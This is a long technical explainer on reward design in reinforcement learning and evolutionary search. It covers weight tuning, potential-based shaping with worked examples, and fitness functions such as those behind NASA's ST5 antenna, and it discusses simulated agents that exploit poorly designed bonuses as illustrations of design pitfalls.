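Li and colleagues show that when policies can be random, the achievable average returns form a convex shape with flat sides, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) concludes that linear weights can then reach every policy on the Pareto front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same result to defend training on weighted sums.

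However, no weight singles out the coin-tossing robot. It is optimal only at w = 2, where A, C and every mixture of them score 4, so the reward does not favor an even split. A designer who wants an average of 1.5 collisions would do better to impose that limit as a constraint than to look for a weight that produces it.

Averages may also be the wrong measure. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a commuter who wants to balance cost and comfort over many journeys from one who wants a reasonable balance on each. The coin-tossing robot has either no collisions in a week or about three. If its owner can repair the damage from two collisions a week but not three, B is the better policy, but averaging over weeks hides its advantage.

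Roijers and colleagues point out that setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing between real alternatives. Few people could say whether a collision is worth 1.9 or 2.1 km/h, but many could look at A, B and C and pick one. When the weights are hard to state, they therefore recommend computing a set of good policies first and then choosing among them. This takes more computation than training for one set of weights, and the set of policies can become large when there are many goals.

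### Scale and ratio

Multiplying the whole reward by α multiplies every return by α. With α at 10 and w at 1.9, the robot's three policies score 40, 31.5 and 43, so C still scores highest. Which policy is best therefore depends only on the ratios between the reward terms, not on the overall scale.

A designer can easily change a ratio between terms when trying to change only the scale. In LunarLander, the landing term has no weight, so multiplying the four weights by ten makes a successful landing count a tenth as much relative to the weighted terms. Changing the units or limits of a single term also changes a ratio, as with the rover's parking time.

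Scale can still affect training. In the random-choice illustration, multiplying the scores by 10 raises the share of C at w = 1.9 from 61% to over 99%, because the bonus for randomness stays the same size while the differences in reward grow. *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC), a common learning algorithm, uses such a bonus to keep the agent exploring. The agent may settle too early on whatever has worked so far if the rewards are too large, or keep acting almost at random if they are too small.

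Dierkes and colleagues tested whether to tune scale separately, using SAC on two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the human-like Humanoid. In one version, they normalised the weights so that only their ratios varied, and tuned the scale, α, separately. In the other, they fixed α at 1 and let the weights range more widely, so scale and ratio varied together. When they also tuned SAC's settings, tuning α separately raised Ant's distance score from 7,625 to 8,199. Humanoid's score rose from 5,846 to 6,033, but the difference was not statistically significant.

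### Tuning the weights and the algorithm together

A learning algorithm has settings of its own, called *hyperparameters*. They include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy, and usually the discount factor. Dierkes and colleagues studied whether the best weights depend on these settings.

They first tested this on LunarLander with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm. They paired one weight with one hyperparameter, tried 100 values of each, and trained agents with ten random seeds for every combination, or 100,000 training runs per pair. The weights were for distance, speed and tilt, and the hyperparameters were the learning rate, the discount factor and λ, a setting that affects how PPO estimates how good past actions were.

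The best weight on distance depended strongly on the hyperparameters, and the best weight on speed less so. The best weight on tilt was close to zero almost everywhere, which suggests that the term was unnecessary. Some regions of successful training had sharp edges, so a small change in a weight could separate a good lander from a bad one. These edges look like the robot's jump at w = 2, but the maps don't show whether they have the same cause or mark where PPO stops finding a good policy that still exists.

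The effect of the weights should depend partly on the discount factor, which determines how much a future landing is worth relative to an immediate reward for approaching. More generally, weights that work in one configuration may fail in another, and a designer can overfit a reward function to a particular algorithm.

Dierkes and colleagues then automated the tuning with a program called DEHB on four tasks: LunarLander, Ant, Humanoid and Wipe, in which a robot arm cleans a table. DEHB tries many settings in short training runs and uses longer runs only for the promising ones. Each search had a budget equal to 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. They ran every search five times and trained ten new agents with each winning configuration. The table gives the median task scores.

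| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

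Tuning both the reward weights and the hyperparameters helped most on Humanoid. On Wipe, most of the gain came from the hyperparameters, but tuning the weights as well raised the score from 132 to 136, a statistically significant improvement that brought the arm close to the maximum of 142. On Ant, tuning the weights added nothing, and with PPO the joint search did slightly but significantly worse than tuning the hyperparameters alone. Tuning only the weights made PPO's landings slower than they were with the defaults. One possible reason is that the search scored each configuration on three training runs, so it could select one that did well by chance.

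The joint search had more numbers to set but was not much slower. With SAC, it usually matched the best result of the separate searches after about a third of its budget. Dierkes and colleagues conclude that joint tuning should be standard practice. That seems reasonable for a new task where nobody knows good values for either part. The case is weaker for a task like Ant, whose default weights already work.

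Much of the benefit may come from trying many weights, rather than from how the search chooses them. In a further comparison, DEHB tuned the hyperparameters while the program drew the weights at random. On Humanoid with SAC, this scored 5,913, not significantly different from the full search's 6,033.

The best weights that the searches found can also be far from the defaults. Humanoid's default reward has a weight of 5 on staying able to walk and 1.25 on distance. In the best configuration for PPO, those weights were 2.82 and 9.28. SAC's best configuration had a similar ratio. The task metric was distance travelled, so it makes sense that a higher relative weight on distance helped.

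In Wipe, the jointly tuned arms did worse than those with only their hyperparameters tuned, 127 against 134, when Dierkes and colleagues scored them by the default reward function instead of by dirt removed. The default function gives the arm reward for touching the table, so an arm that leaves some dirt and keeps contact until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes cleaning quickly. A designer who watched only this reward during training would have preferred the arms that cleaned less well.

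### Paying for consistency

A high average can hide large differences between attempts. Dierkes and colleagues therefore repeated the searches with a *variance penalty*, which subtracts the standard deviation of the task score from its mean. The penalty applies in the outer loop, so it affects which weights and hyperparameters are selected but is not part of the agent's reward.

With joint tuning on Humanoid, the standard deviation fell from 12% of the mean to 1% with SAC and from 7% to 1% with PPO, and the average scores rose slightly. On Ant with PPO, the standard deviation fell from 12% of the mean to 6%, but the average score also fell, from 8,049 to 7,923. On Wipe, the average score fell from 136 to 130 and the standard deviation rose from 8% of the mean to 10%. The penalty counts a point of standard deviation as much as a point of average score, which is itself a choice of weight.

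### Weights that change during training

So far, each training run has used one fixed set of weights. The weights can also change as the agent learns, for example to reward exploration early on and success later. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary search to find schedules for these changes in two small grid worlds where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door.

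The agent always receives the task reward in full, plus three small bonuses for causing any change in its own state ("agency"), visiting unfamiliar states ("novelty") and being near the goal ("reactivity"). Five numbers describe how each bonus's weight rises and falls over training, so a schedule is a list of 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations with 12 candidate schedules, training an agent from scratch for every candidate and scoring it by the task reward alone. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained agents with the best schedules on ten random seeds.

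| Schedule | DoorKey, mean return | KeyCorridor, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

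On DoorKey, all four evolved schedules beat the task reward alone, but the largest gain, 0.076, is smaller than the spread between seeds. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests, because ten seeds may be too few for them. On KeyCorridor, only one evolved schedule beat the task reward alone. Two of the others failed completely on seven of the ten seeds, probably because the search had scored every candidate on a single seed and found schedules that suited that seed.

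The hand-made schedules did much worse. Agents trained for agency, then novelty, then reactivity, an order that imitates how motivation develops in mammals, never solved either task. Every evolved schedule started with novelty instead. The failures may have occurred because agents keep receiving the bonuses for agency and nearness until the episode ends, so they can lose reward by finishing the task.

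Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba takes the failure of equal weights as evidence that timing matters. The experiment doesn't quite show this, since evolution could also change the size of the weights and their ratios. A fairer test would evolve constant weights with the same budget and compare them with the evolved schedules.

Other methods adjust the weights based on how training is going. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model as a judge with four reward terms, notes that a term stops being informative when every attempt scores about the same on it, so a fixed weight on that term is wasted. It updates the weights at regular intervals, giving more weight to terms that are far from their targets, and reports better results than with fixed weights. *SPARD* (2026), also for language models, shifts weight towards the terms with the most potential for further progress and limits sudden changes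 to keep training stable. The two rules can conflict when a term is far from its target and has stopped improving, because *JudgePanel*'s rule would tend to raise its weight and *SPARD*'s would tend to lower it.

In robotics, a teacher program can play the same role. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes one that adjusted the weights on extra rewards as a driving agent became more capable. The program improved on hand-designed rewards in simulation and on a physical off-road vehicle. The paper also describes a 2020 method that learns how much weight to give a designer's extra reward by measuring its effect on the true reward. That method could use a helpful extra reward and learn to ignore a harmful one.

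However, adjusting weights by measured performance does not guarantee anything about the final policy. Bahrpeyma classified 21 entries for methods that add a changing reward to the original one, and none of the methods that chose the added reward by measured performance came with a proof that the best policy for the original task stays the best.

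## When does an extra reward leave the goal unchanged?

Designers add shaping rewards because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that without hints, even the best general exploration strategies may have to visit every state at least once, which is impractical in a large task. A shaping reward provides such hints, much as partial credit in a fitness function does for evolutionary search. However, the agent may learn to collect the shaping rewards and ignore the goal.

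### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, which required learning to balance and steer at the same time. In the first experiments, the agent earned a reward for driving towards the goal but received no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

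A smaller example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An agent stands three steps from a goal that pays 10 and ends the attempt. Each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 1, stepping back costs nothing, and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) ≈ 12.8

If the agent steps forward and back for ever, it earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth

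1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The agent therefore gets about four times as much reward by pacing forever as by walking to the goal. Without the bonus, it would get 9.8 for walking to the goal and nothing for pacing.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) produced this failure deliberately. Their agents had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. In one condition, the agents earned a bonus for every step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and in almost every test their final policies moved in loops.

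### Taking the bonus back

The natural repair is to charge the agent for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that this charge has to take. The designer first chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state a score, usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

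F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, whichever function the designer chose for Φ.

In the example, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and stepping back earns −0.97. The table compares the two ways of rewarding progress.

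| Reward | Walk to the goal | Step forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.80 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step forward | 12.77 | 50.25 |
| Goal, plus potential-based shaping | 12.80 | 3.00 |

The potential adds exactly 3 to both policies, so walking to the goal is still better by 9.80.

To see why this always works, write out the discounted shaping rewards for a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

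(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. A sum that collapses like this is called a *telescoping* sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent continues forever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. It is also zero if the attempt ends in a state whose potential is 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and a policy that was nearly the best remains so.

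Looping can still earn a little shaping reward. In the example, each lap is worth 1.02 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.06. But the shaping reward from endless laps adds up to 3, the same as for walking to the goal, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

### Where the proof needs care

The proof requires the γ in F to match the one in the agent's return, because otherwise the terms do not cancel. If γ is 1, as in some tasks with a definite end, Klassen's slides add the condition that every policy must eventually reach an end state. The potential of that state must be 0.

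In discounted tasks that end, the potential must also be 0 at every end state, including failures. Suppose the example has a dead end three steps from the start that ends the attempt and pays nothing, but the designer has given it a potential of 20. Ending there leaves 0.99³ × 20, about 19.4, in the telescoping sum. The agent would then prefer the dead end to the goal, which is worth only 9.8. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that breaking this rule changes the solution an agent learns, and warns that a potential learned from data may not be 0 at the end states unless the designer enforces it.

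A time limit also leaves part of the extra reward uncancelled, because the agent may be anywhere when time runs out. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, the limit was 324 steps and γ was 0.99, so the uncancelled part was at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### When other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any change that isn't potential-based may produce worse policies, except for multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or shifting it by a constant. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that for any other shaping reward, there is some task in which it produces a worse policy.

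An extra reward that would change the best policy in some tasks can still be harmless in the designer's own task. If the discount factor in the example were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the bonus of 1 would do no harm, because pacing would be worth about 10.3 and walking to the goal about 11.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, a larger set than the changes that are safe in every task.

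Recent methods use this extra freedom mainly to control bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. Bahrpeyma describes one called ADOPS, which Forbes and colleagues published in 2025. It uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus at each step, so that an action that is worse for the real task stays worse once the bonus is included. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very sparse, ADOPS kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without any shaping. However, the guarantee for ADOPS depends on the assumption that training settles on stable policies, whereas the guarantee for a fixed potential does not depend on the learning algorithm.

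According to Bahrpeyma, Lidayan and colleagues (2025) define the potential over everything the agent has experienced so far, not just its current state. If this potential is bounded and only rises during training, the return of the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best return.

### What this means for tuning

Multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential, so a designer can tune the weight on a potential-based term without changing which policy is best. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proves this for a weight η by showing that the value of every action in state s falls by ηΦ(s), so the best action stays the same. With a weight of 10 in the example, walking to the goal is worth 39.8 and pacing is worth 30, so the difference is still 9.8.

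An ordinary bonus leaves the goal unchanged only if it is small enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent one step from the goal can step in and collect 10 plus the bonus, or it can pace back and forth, which is worth about 49.7 times the bonus. Pacing is therefore worth more once the bonus exceeds about 0.205. A designer can calculate this limit for a line of squares, but probably not for a task like riding a bicycle.

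Potentials also make tuning results easier to interpret, because changing the weight on a potential-based term can affect how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

The distance term in the parking reward from earlier is not potential-based, because it penalizes the robot for its distance at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts the two kinds of reward for a robot that has to track a target. The direct version rewards how well the robot is doing, and the potential-based version rewards improvement. If the designer's goal is a clean park, distance is only an aid to learning, and the designer could turn it into a potential with Φ = −d.

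The designer should not make the penalty for getting too close to obstacles potential-based if keeping clear of them is part of the goal. The penalty would then subtract reward when the robot approaches a post and add it back when the robot leaves, so it would not change which policy is best. A potential-based term cannot express anything the designer wants for its own sake. The designer still has to set weights for the terms that do, with all the difficulties that involves.

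The freedom to tune applies to a single weight on the whole potential. The method in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), mentioned earlier, learns its weights from their effect on the true reward and lets them differ for each state and action. The freedom to tune doesn't cover this method, because even if the original shaping reward was potential-based, its terms no longer cancel in general once they are weighted differently. In some tests, the method turned harmful shaping rewards into useful ones.

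The potential can also change over time if the designer handles each step consistently. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if F uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where k counts the steps. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, with help from a model that processes both images and text. Bahrpeyma warns of a trap for algorithms that store old experience and learn from it again. If the program recalculates the arrival term with the latest potential but leaves the departure term as it was, the sum no longer telescopes and the proof fails.

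Gupta and colleagues say that designers rarely use potential-based shaping despite these advantages. Most applications use hand-made rewards that may change the best policy. Rewards written by language models can change it too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* does not claim that its generated rewards leave the best policy unchanged, because nothing forces them into potential-based form.

### A potential as a set of first guesses

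A potential can help an algorithm learn even though it does not change the best policy. Wiewiora (2003) showed how this works for *Q-learning* in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Q-learning keeps a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. After every step, it compares the old estimate with what just happened and moves the estimate part of the way towards the new evidence.

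Wiewiora compared two learners. The first starts with every Q-value at 0 and receives the shaping reward. Its error after a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the ordinary reward and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the new state. The second learner receives no shaping reward, but its Q-values start at Φ(s). Its table is therefore higher by Φ(s′) in the new state and by Φ(s) in the old one, which puts γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into its error as well. Given the same experience, both learners make identical updates, and their tables always differ by Φ(s).

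Within a state, that difference is the same for every action, so any rule that chooses by comparing Q-values will treat the two learners alike. This covers the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, and the most common ways of adding randomness to it. Wiewiora concluded that when states are discrete, designers should set the initial Q-values instead of changing the rewards. The proof is for Q-values stored in a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.

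A potential thus acts as a set of initial guesses at the Q-values, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time needed to find it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial Q-values are too low. In deterministic environments, optimistic values keep that time polynomial.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which is the return of the best policy from there. In the example, these values are 9.80, 9.90 and 10 at three, two and one steps from the goal. With this potential, every step towards the goal has a total reward of 0 and every step back has a total reward of about −0.2, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. However, a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

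Ng and colleagues used approximations. One of their tests was a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves needed by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. They also tried half that potential.

### How much faster an agent can learn

The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from useful states. A designer who stops training early may therefore get a poor policy even though the shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

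Fewer theoretical results address learning speed. Bahrpeyma describes work by Laud and DeJong (2003) on the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole task.

Gupta and colleagues analysed how a designer's hints reduce *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with acting perfectly from the start. Their hint is a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's true value. The estimate may be wrong, but the true value must never exceed β × Ṽ, where β is at least 1. They start with an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. They scale this bonus by Ṽ and cap the algorithm's value estimates at β × Ṽ, but do not add Ṽ itself to the reward.

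The cap lets the algorithm rule out parts of the task. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is at the right-hand end. If going right is worth 0.9 and the cap on everything to the left is 0.5, the algorithm soon stops turning left, and so stops visiting any state it can reach only that way. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound in which the main part of the regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states, the number of actions and the number of attempts. The regret from ruling out the other states grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts.

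Gupta and colleagues' simulations used small mazes and agreed with the analysis. Hints helped most when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with many useless states on one side, and less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very loose hints, with a large β, slowed learning. But they made the hints by randomly distorting the true values, so the simulations show how much an approximately correct hint helps and don't test how often designers can provide one.

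### What happened when agents trained on potentials

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two actual potentials in the grids with a wall or a strip of lava. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the shortest path around obstacles. The agents learned with PPO and saw only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 squares around them. Ten agents trained for 3 million steps in each condition. The scores below are success rates averaged over training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

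| Shaping reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Bonus for getting closer, no potential | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 | Not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents without shaping often failed to find the gap. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit there, since it can point agents toward the lava instead of the gap. In the wall task, agents already learned well without shaping, so there was little to gain, though experts sometimes add shaping rewards to tasks like this. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower. The shortest-path potential needs a complete map, which the agents never saw, so some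 of its advantage may come from the extra information.

Both potentials increased deaths early in training. They were negative everywhere except at the end states, where they had to be 0, so stepping into the lava gave an immediate positive reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent has to learn that. With the larger view, 53% of attempts in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 29% for the shortest-path potential and 22.5% without shaping. The extra deaths would matter for a real robot that could break itself while training, however good its final policy was.

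The low score of 0.65 in the wall task came from three of the ten agents, which never learned and went round in loops until time ran out. The other seven learned well. The three may have failed because a negative potential gives a small reward for standing still. In the three-step example, an agent that stays at the start receives 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 at every step. When rewards are summed without discounting, the failed agents did collect more on attempts that ran out of time than on attempts that reached the goal, about 2.5 to 2.8 compared with 2.1.

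Adding a constant to the potential can turn this reward for standing still into a penalty. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that such a shift made potential-based shaping more effective with neural networks, although in theory it leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end states. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the reward for standing still cannot fully explain the failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the agent's narrow view may make value estimates hard to learn, or that the training software's rescaling of rewards may interfere, but they tested neither explanation.

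## How are the two steps done in evolutionary search?

An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate once, after the whole attempt. In robot design, the program lets a robot act in its environment for a while and then computes a fitness value from what it did, as the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes.

Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* explains that evolution requires only sparse feedback, in the form of one measure of overall performance. The algorithm neither receives nor needs information about which moments of an attempt were good or bad. This makes it easier to use the task metric itself as the score than it is in reinforcement learning. But if every candidate in the first generation fails and gets the same score, there is no basis for selecting among them.

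### Only the order counts

Many evolutionary algorithms select by rank. In a *tournament*, for example, the program draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. A candidate that scores 20 wins whether the next best scores 10 or 19. Multiplying every score by 1,000 or adding 50 to each doesn't change the winner, so the overall scale of the scores has no effect here, though it can affect training in reinforcement learning.

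Some algorithms instead make a candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. If two candidates score 10 and 20, the better one has a 67% chance of being the parent. Adding 100 to both scores lowers that chance to 52%.

Changing the ratio of two weights can change the result under either rule. Suppose one parking controller has an average distance error of 0.2 and a nearness penalty of 0.6, and another has 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weights, their costs are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second wins. Doubling the weight on distance makes the costs 1.0 and 1.1, so the first wins.

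Rank-based selection also makes potential-based shaping useless in its pure form. The shaping adds the same amount to the return of every candidate that starts in the same state, so their order doesn't change. To help this kind of search, a designer has to change the order of the imperfect candidates while keeping the best ones on top.

### From requirements to graded scores

*Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design* (Wilkerson and Tauritz, 2010) sets out steps for designing a fitness function. The designer lists the requirements in the problem's specification, writes one fitness component for each, and combines the components. The most important step is defining degrees of success for requirements that a candidate either meets or fails, because the search becomes "basically a random search" if the fitness function only records pass or fail. For a program that should sort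 a list, the score could measure how close the output is to being sorted.

The main example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the program looks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. The objective replaces the pass-or-fail requirement of visiting every city once with a reward for each new city and a penalty for each repeat. It measures length by counting the entries in the candidate's list of cities. But every valid trip through ten cities has eleven entries, counting the return to the start, so the longest valid trip scores the same as the shortest. Raising the weight on length would not help, because the component measures the wrong thing. The designer would have to add up the distances between cities instead.

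### The antenna for NASA's ST5 mission

The antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission with three small satellites, is an example of both steps on a real engineering problem. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003), Lohn, Linden and colleagues started from two main electrical requirements.

The first concerned *gain*, which measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. It had to be at least 0 dBic (decibels relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions) at angles from 40° to 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way around it. The second concerned the *voltage standing wave ratio* (VSWR), which measures how much signal reflects back along the feed line and equals 1 when none does. It could be at most 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency. The antenna also had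 to weigh under 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide.

The fitness function multiplies three components, and the search tries to make the product as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The *vswr* component is the product of two factors, one for the transmitting frequency and one for the receiving frequency. The transmitting factor equals the measured ratio v when v is between 1.1 and 1.15. Above 1.15 it is v + 2(v − 1.15), which rises three times as steeply. Below 1.1 it stays at 1.1, so the search gains nothing by lowering v further. The receiving factor works the same way but becomes steeper above 1.25.

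The *gain* component covers about 800 directions, in steps of 5°. It starts at 1 and, for each direction with a gain below 0.5 dBic, increases by a tenth of the shortfall. The requirement was 0 dBic, and the extra half decibel allows for errors in the simulation.

The *outlier* component also starts at 1 and adds 0.1 for every direction whose gain is below 0.01 dBic, no matter how far below.

Suppose an invented antenna has ratios of 1.3 for transmitting and 1.2 for receiving, and reaches the target gain everywhere except in 20 directions, where its gain is −0.5 dBic. The vswr factor is 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92, and the gain and outlier factors are both 3, so their product F is about 17.3. Raising the gain to the target in half of the weak directions cuts F to about 7.7. Lowering the transmitting ratio to 1.15 instead cuts it only to about 12.4. The lowest possible F is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21.

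Because F is a product, doubling the whole gain component doubles every antenna's F and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas in a sum it would give gain more influence. To give gain more influence in the product, the designer has to raise the component to a power or change a number inside it, such as the 0.1 that multiplies each shortfall. The goal trees of Chan and colleagues combine branches only by weighted averages, minimums and maximums, so they could include this product only as a single leaf, and the tree's weights could not adjust the balance between its components.

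Lohn and colleagues also scored each design several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. They did this because nobody can build an antenna exactly as designed. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

The resulting antenna met all the performance requirements, but that is little evidence that the formula was the best one. A second algorithm in the same project did not use VSWR and summed the squared shortfalls from a gain target of 3 dBic. Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each algorithm but did not compare the two methods.

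### What changed with the orbit

While the first antenna was going through flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The gain now also had to be at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40°. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Linden, Hornby and colleagues, 2006) describes the changes that followed.

The first design had four identical arms, and its symmetry left it with no signal straight along its axis. No fitness function could have fixed that, so the team searched antennas with a single arm instead. They also dropped the outlier component from the fitness function and added one for smoothness, based on how much the gain varies around the antenna at each angle. The satellite spins about 40 times a minute, so an uneven pattern would make the signal fluctuate.

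The new gain component has a target, a lower "outlier" limit and a weight for every angle. For most angles, the target is 2 dBic and the limit is 0. The penalty before weighting is

- 0, if the gain reaches the target
- target − gain, if the gain is between the limit and the target
- (target − limit) + 3 × (limit − gain), if the gain is below the limit.

At 70° in the higher frequency band, where the weight is 4, the penalty is 4 for a gain of 1 dBic and 20 for a gain of −1 dBic. On the axis, the weight is 0.4, so the penalty for a gain of −1 dBic is only 2. The target there is still 2 dBic, although the mission required only −5 dBic. The low weight partly offsets the demanding target, but an antenna with a gain of −4 dBic on the axis, which meets the mission's requirement, still gets a penalty of 5.6.

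In Chan and colleagues' terms, adding the smoothness component was reward engineering and setting the weights for each angle was reward shaping. The team did both in the same revision that changed the antenna type, and had a new prototype within a month. The antenna flew in March 2006. In tests on a model of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventionally designed ones.

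In the published description of the new formula, the gain component is a sum of penalties that no longer starts at 1, and the three components are still multiplied together. As described, the formula would give an antenna that meets every gain target a score of 0, the best possible, however bad its VSWR is. The description may have left out the starting value of 1 that the program kept.

### The formula with the fifth power

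Chan and colleagues rebuild a different formula as a goal tree and attribute it to ST5. In the original paper, it belongs to an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. The search minimises this sum over six frequencies:

rms(3, v)⁵ + rms(1.5, v) + rms(1, v) + min(0, 15.25 − g₀) + min(0, 10.25 − g₂₀)

Here v is the VSWR, g₀ is the gain straight ahead and g₂₀ is the gain 20° to the side. The function rms(t, v) is the root mean square of the amount by which v exceeds the target t. At a single frequency, this equals the excess.

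Linden and colleagues use the fifth power to penalize ratios above 3 severely. A ratio of 5 exceeds the target of 3 by 2, which adds a penalty of 2⁵ = 32, while the next two terms together add 7.5. A ratio of 3.5 adds only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the severe penalty begins nearer 4. The terms with targets of 1.5 and 1 still reward improvements at lower ratios.

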